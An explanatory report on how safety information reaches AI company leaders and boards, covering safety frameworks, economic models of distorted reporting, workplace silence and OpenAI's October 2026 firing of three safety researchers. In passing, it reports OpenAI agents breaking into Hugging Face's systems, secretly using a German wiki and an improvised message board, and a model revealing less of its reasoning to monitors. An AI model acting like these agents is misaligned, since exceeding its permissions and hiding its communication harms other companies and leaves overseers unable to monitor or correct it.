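# What the leaders of AI companies know about their own compute, safety staffing and risks

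## Who knows what inside an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and sell access to them. A small group of executives decides how big the next model will be, which teams get the chips and when a model goes on sale. They measure almost none of this themselves and rely on reports that other people write and meetings whose agendas other people set.

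An AI company's leadership consists of the chief executive and the executives who decide on research, computing and releases. A separate board of directors appoints and oversees the chief executive. Both need to know at least how much computing the company does and for what, how many of its people work on safety, and what its tests for dangerous abilities have found. They often know less about these things than someone several levels below them. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. Their standard example is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows the car's faults and the buyer does not. A similar gap exists between an engineer who has just seen a worrying test result and an executive who is about to approve the release, although the engineer, unlike the seller, may be eager to share the information.

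### The layers of a large developer

In *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, Palazzolo (2026) put the company's staff at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. Nobody can follow the work of that many people directly, so information reaches the company's leaders through layers of management.

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or arithmetic operations. A team's allocation is the share of compute that the company grants it, though the team may use more or less. Utilisation is the share of available compute that does useful work. If a safety team is allocated 1,000 chips but gets useful work out of 600, an executive who looks only at allocations will overestimate how much safety computing took place.

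Companies divide the work differently, but roughly these facts arise at these layers:

| Layer | Compute | Safety staffing | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Contracts large enough to need its approval | Totals that management presents | Briefings on major releases |
| Chief executive | The overall budget and its split among the largest programmes | The hiring plan | A recommendation to release, delay or add safeguards |
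| Research and product heads | Each team's allocation and its requests for more | Who is really working on what | Findings that threaten a launch date |
| Safety committee | Little | Safeguards that lack people to build them | The compiled evaluation report |
| Infrastructure team | Which chips are busy, idle or broken | Little | Logs of test runs |
| Evaluation teams | The chips they got for testing | Their own numbers | Raw scores, transcripts, doubts about the set-up |
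| Security team and on-call staff | Unexplained load on the machines | Who is on shift | Alarms when a model does something it should not |

Rank is an imperfect guide to what someone sees firsthand. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who reports to the chief executive, Sam Altman, spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo. He presumably learns some facts directly that his fellow executives learn from presentations.

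How test results reach company leaders is better documented than how other information does, because companies publish the process. A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. It relies on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. It also uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

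OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) begins with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can rule on whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive work such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, who makes the decision. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group.

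The board comes last in this chain. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that company leadership will brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on evaluations for major releases. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs the committee, and OpenAI Foundation describes it as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm. The committee has formal power to demand reports and reverse decisions, but it has to know what to ask for, and its regular source of information is the leadership it oversees.

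Anthropic follows a similar order. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. After approving it, those two send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic also commits to showing the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for the company's leaders to conceal a finding.

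It is harder to tell who knows what at Google. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as the body that approves model releases. It also names an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, which advises on long-term questions. Google DeepMind (2025) had described an AGI Safety Council under its co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures. Yet the governance section of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in April 2026, names no person or committee. A release needs the consent of "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell from that section who has read the test results.

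Alarms take a different route. On-call staff, who take turns answering alarms at any hour, may have to escalate a problem to someone with the authority to act on it within minutes. Some alarms come from chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after such a monitor flags something worrying. If the on-call teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists other ways the company may learn of a safety incident, including through employees, users, regulators and the press.

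### Five states a fact can be in

"The company did not know" can describe quite different situations, as an invented example shows. A developer is about to release a model. In one of its cyber tests, the model tries twenty times to break into a copy of a small firm's network, and ten successes would suggest that it has reached a capability threshold. The model succeeds three times with ordinary tools, but it would succeed twelve times with better tools and more time.

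In the first state, nobody has measured the fact, so better reporting lines would not help. The evaluation team ran the ordinary version, got three and moved on. The problem is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time attempt at it as a lower bound on a model's abilities, which implies that some ignorance of this kind is permanent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, argued more broadly that developers do not know what their models can do when they act freely alongside other AI agents. It quoted Altman as saying that "no one fully understands the consequences of this."

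Now suppose that on Monday an engineer tries the better tools and gets twelve. The number looks too high, so she suspects a fault in the scoring and plans to repeat the test next week before telling anyone. This is the second state, in which a team knows something and has not passed it on. Nobody has behaved badly, and most weeks her caution would be right. Companies build channels for such cases. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alerting system, a general forum for safety concerns and an anonymous line for suspected breaches of its policy. All of them depend on someone deciding that what they have seen is worth reporting.

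Suppose instead that she reports the twelve at once, on page 40 of the evaluation report. The chief executive might get only a one-page summary, which accurately puts the model below the threshold "under standard conditions". Or the chief executive might receive the full report and never open it. Both are versions of the third state, in which someone passed the fact on but it was left out of a summary or went unread. The second chief executive is more to blame, since reading the report would have been enough to learn the fact. To an outside investigator the two cases look much alike, because in both there is a dated document and the company as an organisation clearly had the information.

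Real cases do not always fit clearly into the second or third state. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board in late May 2026, but the leaders of incident response were still unaware of it in early July, as OpenAI later acknowledged. Whether this case belongs to the second state or the third depends on whom the team told.

In the fourth state, leadership knows what is on page 40 but the board does not. The chief executive has read the page, judged that extra safeguards will do, and approved the release. At their next meeting, the directors hear that testing is complete. Anthropic's procedure deliberately creates a brief gap of this kind every time, because the board normally receives the report after the approval. Whether the gap matters depends on how long it lasts and on whether the directors get the report itself or a description of it.

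The fifth state is denial. A director or a reporter asks whether any test came close to the threshold, and the chief executive, who remembers the twelve, answers no. An honest chief executive in any of the first three states would give the same answer, though people tend to assume denial whenever a leader's public statement turns out to be false. Showing that a leader lied requires evidence that the fact reached that person and that the person understood it, and such evidence seldom becomes public without a court order or a leak.

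### What leaders know and teams do not

The engineer puzzled by the twelve also doesn't know that leadership has moved the release up to this Friday. If she had known, she would have sent the number on Monday with a warning that it might be wrong. People near the top set budgets and release dates and negotiate with investors and cloud providers, and teams often learn about these decisions and talks late or never.

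The clearest documented case concerns compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned what that meant. It could have been 20% in each year, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team with almost nothing in its second year would be on schedule. So the people who set the budget could tell whether OpenAI was breaking its promise or planning to deliver most of the compute later, but the researchers could not.

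Fortune's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets at quarterly meetings and let researchers request "flex" compute in between. Superiors routinely refused the team's requests, and Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The sources were anonymous and had a side in the dispute. Still, the situation they describe is fairly ordinary in any firm with a budget. The team knew what it needed and had received, while the executives knew what everyone else had asked for.

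AI companies deliberately withhold some information from their staff through compartmentation, which means limiting each piece of information to the people judged to need it. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the safety group's recommendation, though it limits access to highly sensitive material. Anthropic has committed to giving all staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted Risk Report. On paper, these Anthropic employees get more by default than OpenAI employees get on request. Neither arrangement covers the budget or the release calendar.

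### How anyone outside can tell

Published policies are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest for establishing who knows what. They specify who should receive a report, but they don't show that the person read it.

Incident reports go further because a company has access to its own logs and messages, but the company chooses which incidents to write up and what to include. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' use of the wiki only after the news agency Reuters had exposed it. OpenAI's Hugging Face report, on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems, gives a timeline of the agents' actions to the minute but refers to the employees as "an internal team" and "on-call response staff". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the report for including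 essentially none of the employees' reasoning. That reasoning matters most for understanding what people knew and why they did not act.

Outside investigators can correct for this, within the limits that the company sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the same incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The team that noticed the message board had done so in May, so even a candid review of those July dates could miss when somebody first knew.

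Lying in sworn testimony carries a penalty that lying in a press interview does not. But witnesses usually have a stake in the case, their memories are years old, and lawyers on each side ask only the questions that help them. Witnesses can also safely answer "I don't recall" because it is hard to disprove. Leaked messages were written at the time, without a public audience in mind, so they can show that a fact reached a given person on a given day. However, the leaker picks which messages to release, and a reply that would change their meaning may have been made by phone.

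Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they may hold a grievance, their knowledge goes out of date, and each of them saw only part of the company. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an openly speculative post about work that the laboratories keep internal, includes conflicting accounts from two OpenAI insiders. Leo Gao, a researcher there, maintained that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extinction-level risks. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback on several projects when he tried to publish work drawing attention to such risks. Both can be right, and Gao himself warned that his own freedom from pressure did not mean that the average colleague would feel free. Because honest insiders can disagree about what they saw firsthand, a claim that rests on one insider's account deserves less confidence.

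Surveys could smooth out such differences by asking many people the same question, but they work poorly for executives, who are few, easy to identify from their answers and under no pressure to reply. Surveys also record only what people believe they know. To learn whether a chief executive is well informed, a researcher would have to ask for, say, the number of safety staff or the latest cyber score, and check the answer against the company's records.

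No published study of who knows what inside an AI company has turned up, though the search has not been thorough. The closest substitute is an informed guess by Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They estimated that, for a well-connected outside researcher, access to one company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The AI company staff Buck asked gave a similar median figure, and he wished that someone would do "a proper survey". He also guessed that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between such an outsider and the chief executive, even though companies limit what each employee can see.

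That last estimate treats the chief executive as fully informed, which is probably right for deals and budgets. For the twelve successes on page 40, however, the engineer was the fully informed one, and nobody has measured how often engineers know more than the chief executive.

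## Why bad news is lost or softened on its way up

The engineer who got twelve successes works several levels below the chief executive. Her result reaches the top only if each manager in between passes it on, and part of it may get lost even if all of them are honest and want the chief executive to know.

### Loss that nobody intends

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied this kind of loss in the early twentieth century by having people retell a passage, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The participants often felt sure they had dropped only minor details. When Bartlett used drawings, an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn,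 2015) recounts these experiments and quotes psychologists who found the same pattern in virtually every later study of this type.

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson expressed the idea mathematically. In his model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. It falls below 1 partly because instructions get garbled on the way down, and partly because the reports they are based on got garbled on the way up. If *a* is the same at every level, the fraction carried out after *n* levels is *a*ⁿ. At 90% per level, about 59% is left after five levels, and at 80% per level, about 41% is left after four.

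Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow forever. When each manager supervises *s* people, adding a level multiplies the workforce by *s*, and the wage bill grows at about the same rate. Useful output grows only by *a* times *s*, so wages exceed it beyond some size. Applying the formula to a single warning goes beyond its original purpose, and 0.59 is then better read as the chance that the warning arrives intact than as the fraction of it that arrives.

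A company of 4,500 people, about OpenAI's size in July 2026, needs four levels below the chief executive if each manager has ten subordinates. If 90% of the information survives each step up, 66% reaches the chief executive. With five subordinates per manager, the company needs six levels, and 53% reaches the chief executive. But a manager with five subordinates can spend more time with each of them, and if that raised the share surviving each step to 95%, 74% would reach the chief executive. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that the net effect can be positive or negative, so an organisation chart alone doesn't show how well informed the leaders are.

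The formula also assumes that nobody repairs the losses. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring can shrink the errors. For example, a research head who doubts a summary can open the test log or call the engineer. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss the objection because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original, but this doesn't apply when she can check the original. Companies can also give warnings a second route to the top. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated dual hierarchies and other remedies in organisations of 3 to 11 levels. By simple arithmetic, two independent routes that each deliver 59% of warnings will together deliver 83%.

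Field evidence suggests that the loss depends heavily on the kind of information. William Ouchi's *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (1978) used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of supervising people. Control by output (judging staff by measurable results) passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control by behaviour (watching how they work) showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi studied what managers pass down, so applying his findings to reports going up is only a guess. If they do apply, a count such as "three successes out of twenty" would probably reach the chief executive unchanged, but the remark that the testers had used poor tools might well not. A correct number without its caveat could then mislead the chief executive more than a garbled one, because it looks more reliable.

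Even if nobody lost or softened the news, executives would have limited time to hear it. A chief executive who gave each of 4,500 employees one minute a week would spend 75 hours doing it. Williamson pointed out that a fully occupied executive can take in news from a new part of the firm only by giving up detail about the old parts. *Communication and Influence*, a theoretical paper on how people divide their time between contacts, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's view that how often people in an organisation communicate should roughly follow the pattern of authority. If he was right, executives mostly hear from other powerful people, and an engineer on an evaluation team gets little of their time, however important her finding.

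### Managers who want the risk to look smaller

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone wants the news to reach the top. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of what happens when someone doesn't. A sender knows a fact that a receiver has to act on. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it, so economists call the model cheap talk.

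Suppose a product manager knows how risky a new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants precautions that match the risk exactly. The manager wants them slightly weaker, by an amount *b* = 0.1, because precautions delay his launch. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual precautions and the ones they prefer.

The manager cannot credibly report the exact number. If the chief executive believed him, he would report 0.4 whenever the risk was 0.5. She would learn to add 0.1, he would go down to 0.3, and the exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But the words "low" and "high" can still be informative. Suppose he says "low" when the risk is below some cutoff *t* and "high" when it is above. She responds to "low" by setting precautions at the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and to "high" by setting them at the middle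 of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. A manager who sees a risk of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two words, so the precautions he wants, *t* − 0.1, must lie halfway between her two responses. This means *t* − 0.1 = (1 + 2*t*)/4, so *t* = 0.7.

"Low" thus covers every risk below 0.7. When the manager says it, the chief executive takes precautions of 0.35, whether the true risk is 0.05 or 0.65. She cannot learn more from him about the risk, even though she knows exactly how he uses the word. She can still believe him when he says "high", because a manager who sees a risk of 0.9 wants precautions of 0.8, and saying "low" would lead to far fewer than that.

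The number of distinct messages a manager can convey is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At *b* = 0.1, the expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two. At *b* = 0.05 the limit is three, which happens to match the green, amber and red ratings common in project reports, and at *b* = 0.01 it is seven. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the limit is one, so the manager's report is always the same and conveys no information.

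Two words still remove 63% of the chief executive's average squared error compared with no report. The vagueness also hurts the manager. His average loss is about 0.04, against 0.01 if he could commit to reporting the exact risk, but he cannot make that promise credible.

The same calculation applies to someone who wants the risk to look larger. If a safety researcher prefers precautions 0.1 stronger than the chief executive does, the cutoff moves to 0.3, and the researcher reports "high" for any risk above it. A leader therefore learns little from an alarm raised by a known worrier, even when the alarm is justified.

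The exact numbers are not realistic estimates, because the model assumes that the chief executive knows the size of the manager's bias and that the two of them never deal with each other again. In reality they meet every week, she can look things up, and most people dislike lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied senders who can lie but have some reason not to, and found that they exaggerate while a receiver who understands their incentives discounts what they say. The model's general result still carries over, which is that reports become vaguer as the two sides' aims diverge, even if nobody says anything false.

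### Evidence the receiver can check

Test results are often better evidence than talk, because a manager can show the log. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed senders who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and concluded that almost all of it comes out. Suppose five managers each have a different certified risk score, from 1, the safest, to 5. If all of them kept quiet, the chief executive would assume the average, 3, for each, so the managers with a 1 and a 2 would show their scores. The average of the remaining three is 4, so the manager with a 3 would show it too. The average of the last two is 4.5, so the manager with a 4 would do the same. Only the 5 stays hidden, and the chief executive can infer it.

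Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument often fails because it requires the receiver to know that the evidence exists. If a manager may have nothing to show, his silence has an innocent explanation, so managers with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for those with no results.

Suppose again that the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the chief executive believes there is a 50% chance that anyone ran the test. The manager then shows every result below 0.59 and hides every result above it. When the chief executive hears nothing, she assumes a risk of 0.59, the average over untested models and hidden bad results. A model with a true risk of 0.95 then looks much safer than it is. If she is 90% sure that someone ran the test, the cutoff rises only to 0.76. At 99% it is still 0.91, so even a small doubt about whether the test took place lets the manager hide a fair amount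 of bad news.

Dangerous-capability evaluations fit Dye's model well. The chief executive knows that the standard cyber test took place, because the release process requires it, but she doesn't know that an engineer tried better tools on Monday. If the engineer's manager never mentions the result, nobody will read his silence as a bad sign. A list of every test run, even without results, would therefore put pressure on managers to disclose what they found. In Dye's model, a manager who expects a bad result also has a reason not to commission the test, since "we have not tested that" is an acceptable answer.

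### Agreeing with the boss

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how a worker's report to a manager can get distorted even when they agree about what the company should do. The manager pays the worker to find something out but cannot directly observe how good her work is, so he rewards her when her report is close to his own rough impression. This is reasonable, because two people who look carefully at the same thing should usually reach similar answers. But the worker often has some idea of what the manager thinks, and she can earn the reward by moving her report towards it.

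The engineer whose figure is twelve might suspect that her manager expects about four. She would then look more competent if she reported nine instead of twelve. The manager could correct for this if he knew what she thought he expected, but he can only guess. He ends up with a number that partly reflects his own view, and he mistakes it for independent confirmation.

Prendergast found that stronger rewards make the worker try harder to learn the truth but also make her conform more, so a firm may choose weaker incentives to get honest reports. The problem disappears when the firm can later check a report against what happened. Sales forecasts get that check every quarter, but a forecast that an AI model could help someone build a weapon may never get it, which leaves agreement with senior colleagues as one of the few available signs of quality.

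### Reluctance and silence

People also hold back bad news when they have nothing to gain. In an experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, published in 1970, students learned that another participant, due to arrive soon, should phone home for either good or bad news. When the participant came in, students were more likely to pass on the whole message if the news was good. If it was bad, they tended to mention the call but not what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The students had not caused the bad news and had no career at stake, so discomfort alone seems to be enough to make people hold it back.

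Employees also withhold bad news because they fear the consequences or think speaking up is futile. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence is often a property of the whole organisation. In their account, managers centralise decisions and build few channels for criticism when they fear negative feedback, believe they know best and see dissent as unhealthy. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. This was a theory, but it drew on earlier interviews by Kathleen Ryan and Daniel Oestreich with 260 employees of 22 American organisations. More than 70% of those employees feared repercussions if they spoke up.

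Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed up in 2003 by interviewing 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear of being labeled negatively, for example as a troublemaker. The sample is small, and one occasion is a low threshold, since almost anyone who has worked for a few years can remember one. The study shows that the experience is common, but it doesn't estimate how much important information goes missing.

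James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied when people judge it unsafe to speak up. They interviewed about 190 people at all levels of a large high-technology company. The company had an ombudsman and formal grievance procedures, yet half of those who answered its own culture survey had said it was not safe to speak up. Few interviewees based this belief on their own experience. Many repeated stories about somebody who had said the wrong thing in a meeting and was suddenly gone.

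In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which combined these interviews with surveys, Detert and Edmondson identified five beliefs that people take for granted:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally if he helped to create it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the boss's head is disloyal.
- Disagreeing with the boss in public embarrasses him.
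- Speaking up damages a career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other influences such as how open their current boss was. This makes the problem hard for a well-meaning executive to fix, because employees bring the beliefs with them from earlier jobs. But the surveys relied on people to report their own silence, and people may also use these beliefs to justify staying silent.

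The rule about solid data matters most for the engineer who held back her figure of twelve because she wanted to be sure of it. Her colleagues would call that good science, but an outside observer would have trouble telling her caution from fear. Fear is easier to recognise when a whole layer of management shares it, as Nokia's middle managers did when the company was losing the smartphone market.

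### Do executives know only 4% of problems?

Many management blogs claim that top managers know 4% of an organisation's problems, middle managers 9%, supervisors 74% and front-line employees 100%. They call this the "iceberg of ignorance" and credit a Japanese consultant, Sidney Yoshida. The blog A Lean Journey traces it to a study that Yoshida presented at a quality symposium in Mexico City in 1989. Another post, *Organisational Culture*, says he studied a single company, the car-parts maker Calsonic. No published version of the study seems to be available, so readers cannot find out whom Yoshida asked or what he counted as a problem. Leading for Change admits in *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* that it does not know whether the numbers are accurate, but repeats them because they feel right.

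The numbers also show less than people assume. The wording quoted in Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* covers only "front line problems", which the front line knows about almost by definition. A similar count of financing problems would probably find that executives knew about most of them and the front line about few. A chief executive doesn't need to know about every jammed machine, and one who knew about the right 4% of problems would be very well informed.

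If the figures were real, they would also contradict Williamson's assumption that the same share is lost at each level. Supervisors would pass on about an eighth of what they know to middle managers, who would pass on almost half of what reaches them. About two thirds of the total loss would happen between supervisors and middle managers.

A similar but better-documented claim comes from Boeing. *Going to the Gemba* (Welliver, 1992) described an "iceberg of knowledge", in which knowledge of problems sits mostly at the bottom of a company and the power to fix them mostly at the top. It gave no percentages, but it included an example from inside Boeing. In late 1989, management went into contract talks confident that the company's engineers were basically satisfied, and the engineers' union flatly rejected the offer. Managers then talked to thousands of engineers to find out what they had missed.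 A single episode can't establish an average, but this one shows clearly what the leaders believed and how they learned they were wrong.

### Equity and deadlines at AI companies

AI companies usually pay their staff partly in equity, so a finding that delays a major release can cost both the person who reports it and her colleagues money. Some former OpenAI employees had another reason for caution, because the company's exit agreements once put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised it.

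In the cheap-talk model, honest communication depends on how closely the interests of the sender and the receiver align. Equity gives the engineer, her manager and the chief executive similar interests, so they may talk quite frankly among themselves about a risk that all of them would prefer to play down. They have less reason to be frank with people who don't share that stake, such as a director whose main duty is to a safety mission. So equity might do more to keep bad news from a board than from a chief executive. This is speculation from a simple model, and nobody seems to have tested it at an AI company.

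Release deadlines can delay warnings even from staff who don't care about money. An engineer who wants solid data before she speaks may need a week to repeat a test. If the model goes on sale on Friday, executives won't hear her concern before the release. Staff also learn to expect that executives will cite the deadline when someone raises a problem. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about two employees who had warned of poor monitoring. According to the letter, executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so the account is third-hand. If it is accurate, the warning did reach executives, but anyone who heard about their reply had less reason to bring the next one.

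California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a broader version of the charge in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

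Safety researchers at AI companies do often speak up, however. According to the three researchers whose dismissal is described below, 394 OpenAI employees, about 9% of the staff, signed a 2026 petition for slower AI development. Such petitions are rare at ordinary companies, and the interview studies of corporate silence may exaggerate how much these employees keep to themselves.

### The dismissals of October 2026

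OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal described what followed in a story that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in the app Signal for chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later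 OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and that their views played no part. The Associated Press reported this in October 2026, in a story Scripps News ran as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a longer statement, in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific acts.

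The researchers deny leaking anything and give a different account of each case:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing | It had not approved Signal for this use, but Signal was not the only reason for the firings |
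| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove the access, and she reported an accidental opening within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

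The reasons and answers come from the open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and from their posts and interviews. Korbak went further in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), saying he believed that OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni later sounded less certain. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him hoped that the firings were only the result of a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

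Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public information. Disclosure theory counts somewhat against OpenAI, since a company with convincing evidence would normally gain by showing it. But Dye's reply applies here too. OpenAI's silence does not show that its evidence is weak, because employers often keep personnel matters private for legal reasons, and the evidence might itself contain the secrets OpenAI wants to protect.

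The researchers' own warnings had reached senior people. Balesni says he posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable in a channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and later discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive. But the firings could still restrict the flow of information by changing how the remaining colleagues behave. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues argued that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, an employee who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer conversations. Detert and Edmondson's interviewees told similar stories about colleagues who were suddenly gone, usually without knowing the full reason.

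There is little evidence that OpenAI's staff have become quieter. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute, and frightened colleagues would be the most likely to seek him out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected a chilling effect whatever the truth about the firings, and argued that reassurances would not undo it because OpenAI would offer them either way. He thought clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test of the company's intentions. In their letter to Altman, the House Democrats also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. A count of the concerns employees filed in the months before and after the dismissals would be better evidence, although a fall could also mean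 that there was less to report.

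## How internal secrecy keeps facts from leaders

Company rules may stop an employee from sharing a finding even if she isn't afraid to share it and has nothing to gain by withholding it. AI companies use such rules, known as compartmentation, to stop secrets from getting out, but the rules can also keep information from the company's own leaders.

### How a compartment works

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, wrote that each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. Compartmentation still follows that rule. Typically, an organisation gives a project a code name and lists the people who may know about it. The head of the project or a security officer approves additions. People on the list may discuss the work only with one another, and they keep their documents where no one else can open them.

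OpenAI tightened its internal secrecy rules in 2025, according to press reports. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) described stricter control of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. Under a system called "information tenting", only employees formally "read in" to a project could open its material or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. McKay added in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that the rules covered conversations in shared spaces and that the company used computers with no internet connection. All three accounts retell one Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI.

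Secrecy affects leaders most when it limits who can see across projects. City AM described even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project. A head of product might therefore know less about a research project than a junior engineer who has access to it.

OpenAI's internal secrecy was incomplete. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* drew on five people familiar with the company, who recalled that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The accounts of secrecy and of open access may describe different years, or OpenAI may have closely guarded a few projects and left the rest open.

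### Why companies keep secrets from their own staff

The most obvious reason for internal secrecy is to prevent theft. OpenAI reportedly sped up its 2025 changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A tool that can search everything would help a spy as much as it would help a chief executive who doesn't know which report to ask for, and it would help both greatly.

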